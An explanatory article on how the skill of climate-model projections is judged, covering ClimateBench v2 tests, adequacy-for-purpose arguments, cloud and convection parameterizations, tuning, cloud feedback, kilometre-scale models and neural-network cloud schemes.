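Forecasters who issue a ten-day forecast every day can check hundreds of forecasts within a year. Nobody can check a projection for 2050 until 2050, and even then there will be only one outcome to compare it with, for one path of emissions. Until then, modellers have to infer the projection's skill from other evidence.

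Good weather forecasts are weak evidence that a model can predict climate. Pallotta, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models*, point out that a model can forecast well a few days ahead and still have the wrong average climate, the wrong slow fluctuations or no stable climate at all. They tried to simulate the recent past with several versions of NeuralGCM. None of their runs with the version that outputs rainfall directly stayed stable to the end of 2014, a failure that the RMSE of a five-day forecast would not have revealed.

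A good match to today's average climate is weak evidence that a model can predict future climate. Watson-Parris and colleagues cite a 2010 study that found only a weak relation between models' skill at simulating the present climate and the size of the changes they projected. Other studies they cite found that the ranking of models depends heavily on which variable the evaluator chooses.

Watson-Parris and colleagues propose ClimateBench v2, a set of tests meant to make the inference more systematic. Its target is the change in regional temperature and rainfall between 1995–2014 and 2050, given a plausible path of emissions. By 2050 the present state of the ocean will matter less than it does over the next few years, and the slow adjustment of the deep ocean will still be a minor concern. Differences between models are also the largest source of uncertainty at that range for many variables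 and regions. The protocol consists of pass-or-fail entry tests, scores against observations since 2015, and tests in climates unlike today's.

### The entry tests

The entry tests check basic physics. Some of the required ones are:

| Property | Passing range |
|---|---|
| Average energy imbalance of the planet under constant pre-industrial conditions | Less than 0.5 watts per square metre |
| Difference between global precipitation and evaporation under those conditions | Less than 0.05 mm a day |
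| Typical size of El Niño temperature swings (standard deviation) | 0.5 to 1.4°C |
| Warming of land relative to ocean after carbon dioxide quadruples | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| Warming of the Arctic relative to the globe after carbon dioxide quadruples | At least 1.5 times |
| Equilibrium climate sensitivity | 1 to 7°C |
| Forcing in 2015 from particles that people put into the air | −2.0 to −0.5 watts per square metre |

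The first test matters because a model that gains or loses energy for no physical reason may warm or cool by itself, and its users could mistake the drift for a response to carbon dioxide. The range for climate sensitivity is deliberately loose because that test is meant only to catch models with a broken response. The IPCC's very likely range is 2 to 5°C.

Watson-Parris and colleagues applied the tests to 60 CMIP6 models. Published output covered every required test for only seven models. Only 12 had been run in the experiment for the particle test, and eight in one that measures the immediate effect of carbon dioxide on the atmosphere, so there is a result for each test but no overall pass rate. Many models failed on the pre-industrial energy imbalance and on the forcing from particles. Watson-Parris and colleagues attribute many of these failures to known deficiencies in the models. For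 two other tests, on tropical rainfall and on the heat that the ocean carries towards the poles, they leave open whether the models are wrong or the passing range is too narrow.

A model is supposed to pass every required test that applies to it before it receives a score. The published example, however, scores 24 CMIP6 models, at least 17 of which cannot have taken all the tests. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but it means that new models are compared with a "median CMIP6 model" that has not met the requirement for being scored.

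### Scores since 2015

The CMIP6 historical simulations end in 2014, and nearly a third of the warming to date has happened since then. The years from 2015 onwards are therefore an out-of-sample test for those models. Data-driven models can be tested out of sample on the same years only if their training data also ends in 2014.

For the main score, Watson-Parris and colleagues express each simulation as a departure from its own 1985–2014 average. The aim is to predict change, so a constant bias, such as always being 1°C too cold, does not affect the score. Watson-Parris and colleagues then compute the fair CRPS for each year and compare it with that of the median CMIP6 model. For global temperature, the skill of the 24 models ranged from −2.6 (an error 3.6 times the median) to +0.7 (an error 70% below the median). CanESM5, UKESM1-0-LL and KACE-1-0-G did badly because they warmed too fast.

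Predicting no warming gave a skill of about −1.5 to −1.8 for surface temperatures. A második baseline, a two-layer version of the energy-balance equation fitted to observations up to 2014 and combined with a fixed map of how warming varies from place to place, had a skill of +0.3 to +0.4, better than the typical CMIP6 model. A complicated model must beat this baseline too before anyone can claim that it improves a projection of global temperature.

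Other variables were less informative. Global rainfall varies so much from year to year that the scores hardly separated the models. Scores for the planet's energy imbalance were also close, but for the more worrying reason that every model underestimated its increase between 2015 and 2024 by about half. The scores are relative to the median model, so they don't reveal an error that all the models share.

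These scores are based on little data. The temperature comparison has only eight yearly values, from 2015 to 2022. The simulations also omitted two changes in forcing, a 2020 limit on sulphur in ship fuel and the 2022 eruption of the Hunga Tonga volcano, so the scores may reflect errors in the models' inputs rather than in the models. A second score, which compares maps of the recent climate and does count constant biases, ranked different models highest. Watson-Parris and colleagues refuse to combine the results into one ranking, which seems right given how much the order depends on the measure. They also don't rank models by average warming since 2015, because it is a single number and luck could decide the order. They use it only to flag models that are inconsistent with the observed warming, although an idealised calculation suggests that it carries information about 2050.

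### Ancient climates and perfect-model tests

A model can match recent warming for the wrong reasons. In the energy-balance equation, the eventual warming is the net forcing F divided by λ. Suppose greenhouse gases add 3.0 watts per square metre in two models, while reflective particles remove 0.6 in the first and 1.2 in the second. If λ is 1.2 in the first model and 0.9 in the second, both warm by 2.0°C, so both pass a test that checks only this warming. If cleaner air then removes the particles, total warming rises to 2.5°C in the first model and 3.3°C in the second.

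Ancient climates can help to distinguish two such models. At the height of the last ice age, 21,000 years ago, the planet was about 5 to 7°C colder than today, with far less carbon dioxide in the air and no industrial particles. For the same forcing, the second model would cool by a third more than the first, and chemical and biological traces in sediments might show that this is too much. ClimateBench v2 requires a simulation of this period and lists two warmer periods as optional. One of these, 6,000 years ago, tests whether a model can reproduce the summer rain that fell on the Sahara, which successive generations of models have underestimated. The evidence from such periods has large uncertainties, so it will reveal only large errors.

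Data-driven models can also be tested with a perfect-model test, in which a physics-based model stands in for the real world. The developers train their model only on the physics-based model's simulation of the past, then predict its future under a middle emissions scenario. That simulated future is already available, so they can score the prediction immediately. ClimateBench v2 supplies three physics-based models for this test, with climate sensitivities of 5.2, 3.6 and 2.3°C. A network that had only learned to continue a typical warming trend might succeed with one of them by chance, but it would be unlikely to succeed with all three. Unfortunately, only the test on the most sensitive model is compulsory, so developers can skip the other two, which would help rule out luck.

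Success would show that a network can learn a simulated climate's response from its past, but the real climate may contain processes that all three physics-based models lack. Watson-Parris and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a projection, so failing them can count heavily against a model. They treat the link between good scores and accuracy in 2050 as a working hypothesis.

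### Adequate for what?

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009) that a climate model's matches with observations can confirm only the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose. She was responding to Elisabeth Lloyd, who had argued that such matches confirm climate models. Parker rejects the claim that a model that passes many tests is probably true, or close to it.

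In her part of *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling* (Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker, 2020), she argues that it makes little sense to confirm a climate model as a whole, because everyone knows from the start that it contains false assumptions. Evaluators should instead ask whether the model is accurate enough in the respects that matter for a given task, and choose their measures accordingly. Past successes count as evidence for a new task only if that task depends on the same processes at a similar level of detail. The best value for a constant in a parameterization can also differ between tasks, because the constant may compensate for different errors in each.

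Climate scientists already judge models by purpose to some extent. Several CMIP6 models had unusually high climate sensitivities but performed well on many other measures. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how scientists gave some of these models less weight or none when estimating future warming, but kept them for some other variables.

One purpose of a global model is to predict global warming between 1995–2014 and 2050 to within, say, 0.3°C, for a given path of emissions. Most of the relevant evidence concerns the planet's energy: the pre-industrial balance, the forcing from particles, the warming since 2015 and the cooling in the ice age. There would be a good case for using a model that did well on all of these, even if its rainfall was wrong in many places. The model might not need much geographical detail either. Parker's book *Climate Science* (2025) notes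 that energy-balance models are useful for some purposes but clearly inadequate for questions about regional change.

The second purpose is to predict rain and snow in the basin of North America's Great Lakes. Winsberg, Morrison and Harvard use this region in *Climate Models for Guiding Action* to show how a model can be adequate for one task and inadequate for another. Treating the lakes as a simple wet surface, or even as patches of ocean, may be acceptable for estimating climate sensitivity. Predicting regional precipitation requires three-dimensional lakes that exchange heat and moisture realistically with the air and the surrounding land. An evaluator would want to check when the simulated lakes freeze, which hardly matters for the first purpose. The CMIP models also produce widely different results for precipitation around the lakes.

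ClimateBench v2 is less useful for this second purpose, although its target includes regional rainfall. Global rainfall scores barely distinguish the models, and the protocol leaves detailed tests of winds and storm tracks to AIMIP because some of the models it covers don't simulate these features. A model's high overall ranking would therefore be poor evidence of how well it performs in a single basin.

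Maps of model output can hide the difference. Winsberg and colleagues use the term "pseudo-detail" for small-scale features that help the larger simulation work but don't describe anything real. Some models, for example, put wetlands along coasts that have none, because this solves a problem in joining the land and ocean components. A map of such a coast shows a precise value for every cell, with nothing to mark which values are meaningful. Winsberg and colleagues also say that global models can't reliably answer questions about the water supply of the Upper Colorado River basin, even though their output includes numbers for it.

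Parker's approach helps evaluators choose relevant evidence, but it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough, which may remain unclear for conditions that nobody has observed. She suggests looking for a related purpose that the evidence does support. For example, it may be uncertain whether today's models can project the future to a stated accuracy, even though there are good reasons to think their projections are plausible. A water manager in the Great Lakes basin could then use the models to find a range of futures to prepare for, without treating any of them, or their average, as a forecast.

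## How physics-based models represent clouds

A physics-based model's accuracy in predicting global warming depends heavily on how it represents clouds. Clouds cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping infrared heat, and a change of roughly a tenth in either effect would be comparable to the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. A typical global model uses parameterizations to estimate how much of each grid cell is cloudy, how much air is rising in storms and how much rain falls, based on the cell's average conditions rather than on simulations of individual clouds.

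### Cloud cover

Cloud forms where the relative humidity reaches 100%. If the average humidity of a 110 km cell is 90%, some parts of the cell are moister and may well be saturated. A model that formed cloud only when the whole cell reached 100% would therefore produce far too little cloud.

A common solution is the Sundqvist scheme from 1989. *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization* (2023) describes the version in ICON, a German weather and climate model. Cloud appears once the cell's relative humidity (RH) passes a critical value (RHcrit), and covers more of the cell as the humidity rises.

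The formula follows from a simple picture of the cell. Suppose a fraction C of it is cloudy, with a humidity of 1 (that is, 100%). Suppose also that the clear part gets steadily moister as the cloud spreads, from RHcrit when there is no cloud to 1 when the sky is overcast. The humidity of the clear part is then RHcrit + C(1 − RHcrit). Averaging over the two parts gives

1 − RH = (1 − C)² × (1 − RHcrit)

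and therefore

C = 1 − √[ (1 − RH) / (1 − RHcrit) ]

At 90% humidity and a threshold of 0.8, the cloud cover is 1 − √(0.1/0.2), or 29%. With a threshold of 0.7 it is 42%. Suppose that cloud reflects 50% of sunlight, the sea below reflects 10%, and the cell receives the global average of 340 watts per square metre. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 then makes the cell reflect about 18 watts per square metre more. That is over four times the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, although only in cells this humid.

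Nobody can look up the right threshold, because it represents how unevenly moisture is spread within a cell. In ICON it varies with height, and the scheme has four adjustable constants in all. A more basic difficulty, listed in *Deep Learning Based Cloud Cover Parameterization for ICON* (2021), is that humidity doesn't determine cloud cover. In one set of observations from two to three kilometres up, almost any amount of cloud was about equally likely at 80% humidity. The real atmosphere also doesn't seem to have a clear threshold.

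The French ARP-GEM models instead assume a roughly bell-shaped spread of moisture around the cell's average and treat the part above saturation as cloud. *The ARP-GEM1 Global Atmosphere Model. Part I* explains that a critical relative humidity sets the width of this spread, so the scheme still depends on the same uncertain number. The Xu-Randall scheme, which also uses the amount of water and ice already in the cloud, has matched satellite radar data better than Sundqvist's scheme.

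### Thunderstorms as plumes

Thunderstorms need separate treatment because they carry heat and moisture from near the surface to the top of the weather layer within about an hour. Most global models use a mass-flux scheme, an approach that draws heavily on a 1974 paper by Akio Arakawa and Wayne Schubert. Arakawa and Schubert represented the storms in a cell as a collection of idealised rising plumes of different heights. Many later schemes use a single average plume. *Global Kilometer-Scale Simulations with ARP-GEM2* (Geoffroy and Saint-Martin, 2025) describes the single-plume scheme in ARP-GEM2 in unusual detail.

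The calculation begins with a trigger, which determines whether convection starts. The scheme lifts an imaginary parcel of air from near the surface. The parcel cools as it expands, its vapour condenses, and the condensation releases heat. If the parcel is then warmer than the surrounding air, it keeps rising. ARP-GEM2 starts deep convection only if the resulting cloud would be at least 300 hectopascals thick, nearly a third of the atmosphere by mass.

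A real plume also mixes with its surroundings. It draws in drier air, which modellers call entrainment, and sheds some of its own, which they call detrainment. If M is the mass of air rising through each square metre per second, and ε and δ are the rates of entrainment and detrainment per metre of height, then

(1/M) dM/dz = ε − δ

After the plume has climbed a height z, the share of its air that came from the cloud base is e^(−εz), where ε is the entrainment rate. If ε is 0.2 per kilometre, 14% is left after 10 km. If it is 0.4 per kilometre, only 2% is left, and the plume will probably lose its buoyancy long before then. The entrainment rate therefore largely determines how tall the storms grow, but modellers can't measure it directly for a whole population of clouds.

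The scheme must next decide how much air rises in total. This step is the closure, and Arakawa and Schubert's answer to it was their most influential idea. Large-scale winds, sunlight and heat from the surface keep making the air less stable, while storms make it more stable. Storms act quickly, so the two effects should almost balance. If G is the rate at which the large-scale weather adds energy that plumes could use, and K is the rate at which one unit of rising air removes it, then

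G − K × M ≈ 0, so M ≈ G/K

For example, if the weather adds 100 joules per kilogram each hour, and each 0.01 kilograms of air rising per square metre per second removes 50 joules per kilogram each hour, then M must be 0.02. Arakawa and Schubert solved such equations for all their plume sizes together, because tall plumes also stabilise the air for short ones. The closure assumes that storms act much faster than the weather around them changes, which is only roughly true because a large cluster of thunderstorms can last for a day.

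Finally, the scheme turns some of the condensed water into rain and returns the average heating and drying to the grid. Most of the heating happens outside the plumes, where air sinks to replace the rising air and warms as it is compressed. Condensing enough vapour for 10 mm of rain a day releases a large amount of heat, about 290 watts per square metre.

At a grid spacing of 25 km, ARP-GEM2's convection scheme produces too many tropical days with around 10 mm of rain, and most climate models have a similar excess of moderate rain. With the weaker mixing of the model's first version, the scheme also produces too few days with more than 30 mm. It also weakens or eliminates some of the waves that organise tropical rain. But when Geoffroy and Saint-Martin switched it off, the map of average rainfall became less accurate, so modellers have to compromise between getting the averages right and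 getting the variability right.

### Droplets, turbulence and ocean eddies

Cloud droplets are about a hundredth of a millimetre across, so every climate model approximates them, however fine its grid. The microphysics scheme tracks the mass of a few kinds of water. ARP-GEM2 has four: cloud liquid, cloud ice, rain and snow. A simple rule for how droplets merge into rain, which goes back to Edwin Kessler in 1969, is

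rain formation = k × (q − q₀), when q is above q₀

Here q is the amount of cloud water and q₀ is the amount at which rain begins. With a larger k, clouds lose their water sooner and reflect less sunlight. Geoffroy and Saint-Martin call the corresponding rate for ice highly uncertain and use it to adjust how much heat the planet loses to space.

Turbulence near the surface determines whether low clouds persist. Sheets of stratocumulus over cool oceans are often only a few hundred metres thick, with dry air directly above, so slightly too much mixing at the top dries them out. Geoffroy and Saint-Martin got more stratocumulus by preventing two of their schemes from both mixing the same air. They also kept a 20-metre constant that controls how plumes overshoot the cloud top, because setting it to zero drastically reduces the cloud.

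Ocean models have the same problem with eddies, the swirls that do much of the ocean's mixing. Eddies are about 100 km across in the tropics but 10 km or less near the poles, while most CMIP ocean grids are spaced roughly 25 to 100 km apart. Eddies tend to flatten sloping layers of dense and light water. A standard parameterization by Peter Gent and James McWilliams reproduces this flattening without simulating the eddies, but it may make the current around Antarctica respond too strongly to changes in the wind. That matters for climate projections because the Southern Ocean takes up a great deal of heat.

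### Small cloud models inside large cells

In 1999 Wojciech Grabowski and Piotr Smolarkiewicz proposed replacing the convection scheme with a small cloud simulation in every cell. Marat Khairoutdinov and David Randall built this into an American climate model two years later, and the method became known as superparameterization. A typical version puts a row of 32 columns, each 4 km wide, inside each large cell. The large model passes its winds, temperature and humidity to the row, which simulates storms in steps of perhaps 20 seconds and returns their average heating and drying.

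Superparameterization needs no plume, trigger or closure, and what happened an hour ago can affect how its storms develop. Models of this kind tend to be better at simulating the daily timing of rain over land and the Madden-Julian oscillation, a band of tropical storms that drifts eastwards over a month or two. They also need roughly a hundred times as much computation as the models they replace. Columns 4 km wide are still much too coarse for low clouds, and a storm that leaves one end of the row usually re-enters at the other instead of moving to the next cell. Superparameterization never replaced ordinary schemes, but it later became a valuable source of training data for learned ones.

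### Tuning

All these schemes contain constants that observations don't determine. The rates at which rain and snow form can't be observed (*Impact of parametric uncertainties on the present-day climate*), so modellers adjust them until the planet's energy budget balances, a process called tuning. A 2017 survey of modelling centres, summarised by Hourdin (2020), found that most tune for radiation first and adjust mainly the cloud constants, because those affect radiation most.

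Modellers have good reason to start with radiation, because in the energy-balance equation with λ at 1.3, a spurious imbalance of 1 watt per square metre would eventually warm the planet by nearly 0.8°C with no forcing. But the balance is a single number, and modellers can adjust many constants to reach it.

ARP-GEM2 shows what the adjustments look like. Geoffroy and Saint-Martin retuned it for each grid:

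| Constant | 25 km | 12.6 km | 2.6 km | 1.3 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical humidity, low clouds | 97% | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Critical humidity, high clouds | 80% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Cloud water at which rain begins (mg per kg of air) | 300 | 350 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Fall speed of snow and other frozen precipitation (m/s) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The critical humidity in the first row changes in the wrong direction. Smaller cells should be more uniform, so it should approach 100% as the grid gets finer. Geoffroy and Saint-Martin had to lower it because the model otherwise lost low cloud, and they can only suggest possible reasons for the loss. The constant evidently compensates for an error elsewhere in the model. The fourfold increase in snow's fall speed in the last row is easier to defend, since finer grids simulate more of the strong updraughts that produce fast-falling hail,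 but the fall speed of real snow doesn't depend on the grid.

Tuning can also hide errors that affect predictions of future climate. Suppose real clouds cover 60% of a region and reflect 40% of the sunlight that hits them, while a model's clouds cover 40% and reflect 60%. Both reflect 24% of the region's sunlight, so the model matches the real total. But if warming then removes cloud from 3% of the region, the real region absorbs an extra 4.1 watts per square metre, while the model region absorbs an extra 6.1. This assumes 340 watts per square metre of incoming sunlight and ignores what the sea reflects.

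Errors cancel between regions too. Ogura (2017) notes in *Effectiveness and limitations of parameter tuning* that clouds in climate models tend to cool the low-latitude oceans too much and the Southern Ocean too little. Geoffroy and Saint-Martin produced a similar pattern when they switched off deep convection in their 2.6 km model. The simulated planet then lost too much heat to space, by 5 watts per square metre. Retuning the ice clouds removed most of the global error, but the deep tropics still lost too much heat and the higher latitudes now lost too little.

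The effect of tuning on predicted warming varies from model to model. In *Tuning the climate of a global model*, Mauritsen and colleagues (2012) tuned the Max Planck Institute's model in three plausible ways, and its climate sensitivity changed less than they had expected. In *Cloud tunings in a coupled climate model*, Golaz, Horowitz and Levy built two alternative versions of an American model, CM3, with different cloud constants but the same radiation balance. The present-day climates were almost indistinguishable, but the cooling from particles' effect on clouds differed by as much as 1.2 watts per square metre, enough to produce very different warming over the 20th century.

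The Max Planck modellers later found that they could adjust their model's climate sensitivity after all. A new version under development had a much higher sensitivity, and they discovered that stronger mixing in shallow clouds could largely undo the increase. They then tuned the sensitivity to about 3°C, down from 3.5°C in the previous generation, so that the model would match the warming of the 20th century. This was a sensible way to build a useful model, and they were open about it. But it means the model's match to that warming is no longer an independent test.

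Errors may cancel even when nobody intends it. Song, Werapitiya and colleagues (2025) found that one cause is how efficiently a model's clouds turn water into rain. This efficiency affects both the cooling from particles and the clouds' response to warming, and their effects on past temperature offset each other. Models can then match the historical record more easily, so the record does less to narrow down future warming. Some real models therefore resemble the two imaginary ones in the previous section, which had different particle forcing but the same past warming.

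Modellers have begun to automate tuning, partly because it traditionally takes many simulations (Bonnet, Pastori and colleagues, 2024). *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) describes one approach to tuning ICON. A fast emulator learns from short runs how the model responds to its constants and rules out implausible values. A search then looks for the best remaining combination, using one-month simulations that start in January and July. *Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model Through Equation Discovery* (2025) presents a pipeline in which people choose only the targets and the constants to adjust. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) tests automated tuning on a single column of air. The search found constants that reproduced the target cloud profiles, but the targets were synthetic and so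 easier to match than real clouds would be.

Automation makes tuning faster and easier to repeat, but the closest match can still come from parameter values whose errors cancel. A one-month run also can't show how the clouds will respond to warming.

### How clouds respond to warming

That response is the cloud feedback, the change in the planet's energy budget that clouds cause for each degree of warming. A positive feedback lowers λ and so increases the eventual warming. Much of the debate about cloud feedback concerns three processes.

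Low clouds over the oceans reflect a lot of sunlight but trap little heat, because their tops are nearly as warm as the sea. In a warmer climate, mixing tends to bring more dry air into them from above, which shrinks them. Observations suggest this loss is real, but climate models agree less about its size, mostly because their low clouds respond differently to the same conditions.

The high clouds at the tops of tropical storms rise as the air warms and stay at nearly the same temperature. They therefore send almost no extra heat to space, even though the surface below is warmer. This feedback is also positive, and physicists understand it well. The broad anvils that spread out from storms may shrink and let more heat escape, which would counteract this feedback.

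The third process is a shift from ice to liquid in clouds. Many clouds at higher latitudes contain both ice crystals and water droplets that stay liquid below freezing. Warming replaces some of the ice with droplets, which are smaller and more numerous and so reflect more sunlight. This slows warming until the ice runs out, so a model with too much ice in today's clouds exaggerates this slowing. Several centres reduced the ice in their models for CMIP6, which probably helps explain why some of those models warm so fast.

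In 2020 Steven Sherwood and 24 colleagues published *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, which combined observations, theory, detailed cloud simulations and global models. Their estimates, with one standard deviation, were:

| Change in clouds | Feedback (watts per square metre per °C) |
|---|---|
| High clouds rise | +0.20 ± 0.10 |
| Tropical anvils change in area | −0.20 ± 0.20 |
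| Low clouds over tropical oceans shrink | +0.25 ± 0.16 |
| Low clouds over mid-latitude oceans shrink | +0.12 ± 0.12 |
| Clouds over land shrink | +0.08 ± 0.08 |
| High-latitude low clouds change in brightness | 0.00 ± 0.10 |
| Total | +0.45 ± 0.33 |

The IPCC's sixth assessment, a year later, gave a similar total of +0.42, with a very likely range of −0.10 to +0.94. Its best estimate of λ, with all feedbacks included, was 1.16, which gives 3.4°C of eventual warming for a forcing of 3.9 watts per square metre. Without any cloud feedback, λ would be 1.58 and the warming 2.5°C. Changing only the cloud feedback, from the bottom of its range to the top, raises the warming from 2.3°C to 6.1°C.

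The range is lopsided because λ is in the denominator, so each further reduction in λ adds more warming than the last. The IPCC also used the warming since 1850 and evidence from ancient climates, and its best estimate was 3°C. Sherwood and colleagues' 66% range was 2.6 to 3.9°C.

Hill (2025), in *Cloud Feedback Uncertainty in the Equatorial Pacific Across CMIP6 Models*, still attributes the differences in climate sensitivity between models mainly to clouds, and feedbacks in tropical clouds are especially uncertain. Hill concludes that climate models alone aren't suitable for estimating climate sensitivity. They remain necessary for predicting changes in rainfall and severe weather, but many of the predicted changes depend on the model's sensitivity.

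### Kilometre-scale models

The most direct way to avoid a convection scheme is to make the cells small enough to simulate storms. Several groups now run global models with cells of 1 to 5 km. These models compute the larger updraughts and the flow around mountains from the equations of motion, but they still approximate droplets, turbulence, radiation and most low clouds.

Even a model with 2.6 km cells only partly resolves storms. Geoffroy and Saint-Martin note that the smallest motion a model represents properly is four to ten times the width of its cells, which in this case is 10 to 26 km, larger than many thunderstorms. This may explain why their model still benefits from a weak convection scheme. Without one, the tropics are too dry and the model tends to produce two bands of rain along the equator in places where there should be one, a common fault of coarse models. However, the frequencies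 of light and heavy rain are closest to observations at 2.6 km with the scheme off.

Prein, Pothapakula and colleagues (2026), in *From single storms to large-scale waves*, had more success without a convection scheme. They simulated four years with ICON on a 2.5 km grid, using observed sea temperatures and no extra tuning. The model produced a single tropical rain band, as well as realistic hourly rainfall, tropical cyclones and daily timing of rain. But summers over the continents were too warm and dry, partly because too much sunlight reached the ground. Large clusters of storms were too rare over the oceans and too common over tropical land. Caldwell, Terai and colleagues (2021), in *Convection-permitting simulations with the E3SM global atmosphere model*, also found in a 40-day run that a finer grid helped with many old faults, but not all of them.

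Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was. The four-year ICON simulation took about four days per simulated year on 960 graphics processors. Saint-Martin, Geoffroy and Dayon (2026), in *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations*, ran ARP-GEM2 at 2.6 km from 1976 to 2099, using about 2% of the annual computing budget of Météo-France, the French weather service. The run has smaller errors than most CMIP6 models for several averages, and it includes rainfall on islands that a coarse grid leaves out. But its sea temperatures came from a coarser model, NorESM, and its global warming closely follows NorESM's. The simulation therefore adds local detail to NorESM's projection but doesn't test whether NorESM's climate sensitivity is right.

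Such a test needs an ocean that responds to the atmosphere. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) ran a version of ICON with ocean, land, vegetation and carbon on a 1.25 km grid. It simulated 146 days per day of computing on 20,480 processors of JUPITER, a German supercomputer. At that speed, simulating a century would take most of the machine about eight months. The published runs were speed tests covering only three simulated hours, so they provide no evidence about climate.

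Longer runs with a full ocean use coarser grids. The European project *nextGEMS* (2025) produced 30-year simulations with two models, using atmospheric cells 9 to 10 km wide and ocean cells about 5 km wide. The runs start in January 2020 and follow a scenario of future emissions (*Evaluating local climate in global storm-resolving models with the Köppen-Geiger classification*, 2026), so most of the years they cover can't be checked against observations yet.

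To study cloud feedback, modellers use an experiment that needs less computing. They run the atmosphere twice, once with present sea temperatures and once with the whole sea surface 4°C warmer, and compare the energy budgets. In *Climate sensitivity and relative humidity changes in global storm-resolving model simulations*, Merlis, Cheng and colleagues (2024) did this with two-year runs of X-SHiELD, an American model with 3.25 km cells and no deep convection scheme. The sensitivity was 2.3°C for doubled carbon dioxide, close to the CMIP6 average of 2.4°C in the same experiment. Both figures are lower than the IPCC's 3°C partly because the experiment leaves out melting sea ice and uneven ocean warming.

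This agreement is mildly reassuring about conventional models, but it is partly a coincidence. Changes in reflected sunlight had almost no net effect on warming in X-SHiELD, whereas they added to warming in the average CMIP6 model. X-SHiELD offset this difference because its heat loss to space increased less. It also absorbed about 7 watts per square metre too much sunlight in the present climate, because tuning it thoroughly would have required too much computation. *Radiative, Hydrologic, and Circulation Responses to Warming in Cess-Potter Simulations* (Terai, Keen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same type of experiment with SCREAM, the 3.25 km version of E3SM. SCREAM's large-scale response was also broadly like that of 100 km models.

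Results from ICON make all of these values less certain. Schmidt, Toda and colleagues (2026), in *More positive climate feedback with higher resolution*, repeated the experiment with cells 20, 10 and 5 km wide. The feedback became more positive as the cells shrank, and the change from 20 to 5 km was about as large as the whole spread among CMIP6 models. At 5 km, ICON's total was very close to X-SHiELD's, but the contributions from sunlight and infrared heat were significantly different. *ICON Simulations Suggest Model-Dependent Cloud Feedbacks in Global Storm-Resolving Models* also reports a different balance between the two. In that study, however, ICON's feedbacks were remarkably consistent across two grids, so the effect of cell size may depend on which grids are compared. Models without a convection scheme still disagree about how clouds respond to warming, and the most likely reasons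 are their remaining approximations for droplets, turbulence and low clouds.

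## Experiments with cloud schemes learned from data

Kilometre-scale models and superparameterization simulate storms instead of estimating their effects, but both need far more computation than a conventional climate model. Researchers have tried to get similar results with less computation by training a neural network on the output of a detailed simulation and using the network as the cloud scheme of a coarse model. In these hybrid models, the network supplies some or all of P, the part of each time step that the equations of motion don't cover.

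### From a fine simulation to a learned scheme

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Global climate modeling with improved precipitation characteristics by learning physics*, describe each stage of this process for GRIST, a Chinese weather and climate model. They first ran GRIST with 5 km cells and no convection scheme for four 20-day periods in different seasons. They then averaged the output over cells about 30 km wide and worked out what a cloud scheme would have had to contribute in each one. If X̄ is the averaged state, the missing part is

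P = [X̄(t + Δt) − X̄(t)] / Δt − D(X̄)

This is the total change minus the change caused by the large-scale winds. For example, if the winds alone would have cooled the air in a cell by 0.3°C in an hour, but it warmed by 0.5°C, then clouds, radiation and turbulence must have warmed it by 0.8°C.

The network takes the temperature, humidity and winds at 30 levels in one column of air, plus the pressure, and outputs the heating and drying at each level. It computes these through layers of weighted sums, most of them followed by a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights, about 500,000 of them, to reduce the average error over 373 million example columns. Wang and colleagues then put the trained network into a version of GRIST with 120 km cells, which runs it for every column at every time step.

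The conventional schemes still supply the heating in the lowest four levels and the drying in the lowest two, because the model otherwise crashed within days. Wang and colleagues also ignore the network's output above roughly 9 km.

There is no single correct way to average a fine simulation, and the choice affects what the network learns. Superparameterized models avoid this problem because each large cell contains its own small cloud model, whose inputs and outputs researchers can record exactly. ClimSim, a public dataset, contains ten years of such records from a superparameterized version of E3SM, saved every 20 minutes. The finer of its two main versions has cells about 1.5 degrees wide and takes up about 41 terabytes. A 2024 competition to predict the small models' output from the large-scale conditions attracted more than 690 final entries.

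A network also learns the faults of the simulation it trains on. In *Beyond the Training Data*, Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025) compared ClimSim's average rainfall at each latitude with observations. ClimSim's error was more than twice that of the German model ICON with a conventional convection scheme. A network that imitated ClimSim perfectly would therefore make ICON's rainfall less accurate.

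### Offline and online tests

An offline test gives the network stored columns that it didn't see in training and compares its output with the stored answers. The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(error)² / Σ(departure from the average)²

This is the same skill score that forecasters use, with squared error as the measure and the average as the baseline.

In an online test, the network runs inside the climate model, so its errors at one step change its inputs at the next. Suppose one network makes an error 1% larger at each half-hour step, while another makes it 1% smaller. Their offline scores might be almost identical. But after 30 days, or 1,440 steps, the first network has multiplied the error by about 1.7 million, and the second has nearly eliminated it. Offline training can't favour the second network, because it scores each step separately and always starts from a correct state.

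Unfamiliar inputs make this worse. The stored columns all come from a simulation that was working properly. Once the network's errors make a column moister than any in the training data, the network's training no longer determines its output. It may add still more moisture, until the values become impossible and the program stops.

Wang and colleagues found that a network's random initial weights can determine whether it remains stable online. They trained eight networks that differed only in these initial weights. All eight passed the offline tests and ran online for at least three months. Two were still stable after six years, but the other six eventually became unstable.

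*From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, by Ellen Sarauer and colleagues, reports a similar problem with a network that calculates how droplets, ice and rain form in ICON. These are some of the versions they tested:

| Training samples | Weights in the network | Offline R² | Time before instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,000 | 0.67 | 5 days |
| 1 million | 340,000 | 0.69 | 4 months |
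| 5 million | 340,000 | 0.72 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 340,000 | 0.73 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 340,000 | 0.74 | At least 10 years |
| 20 million | 6,700 | 0.68 | 2 months |
| 20 million | 88,000 | 0.71 | 2 years |

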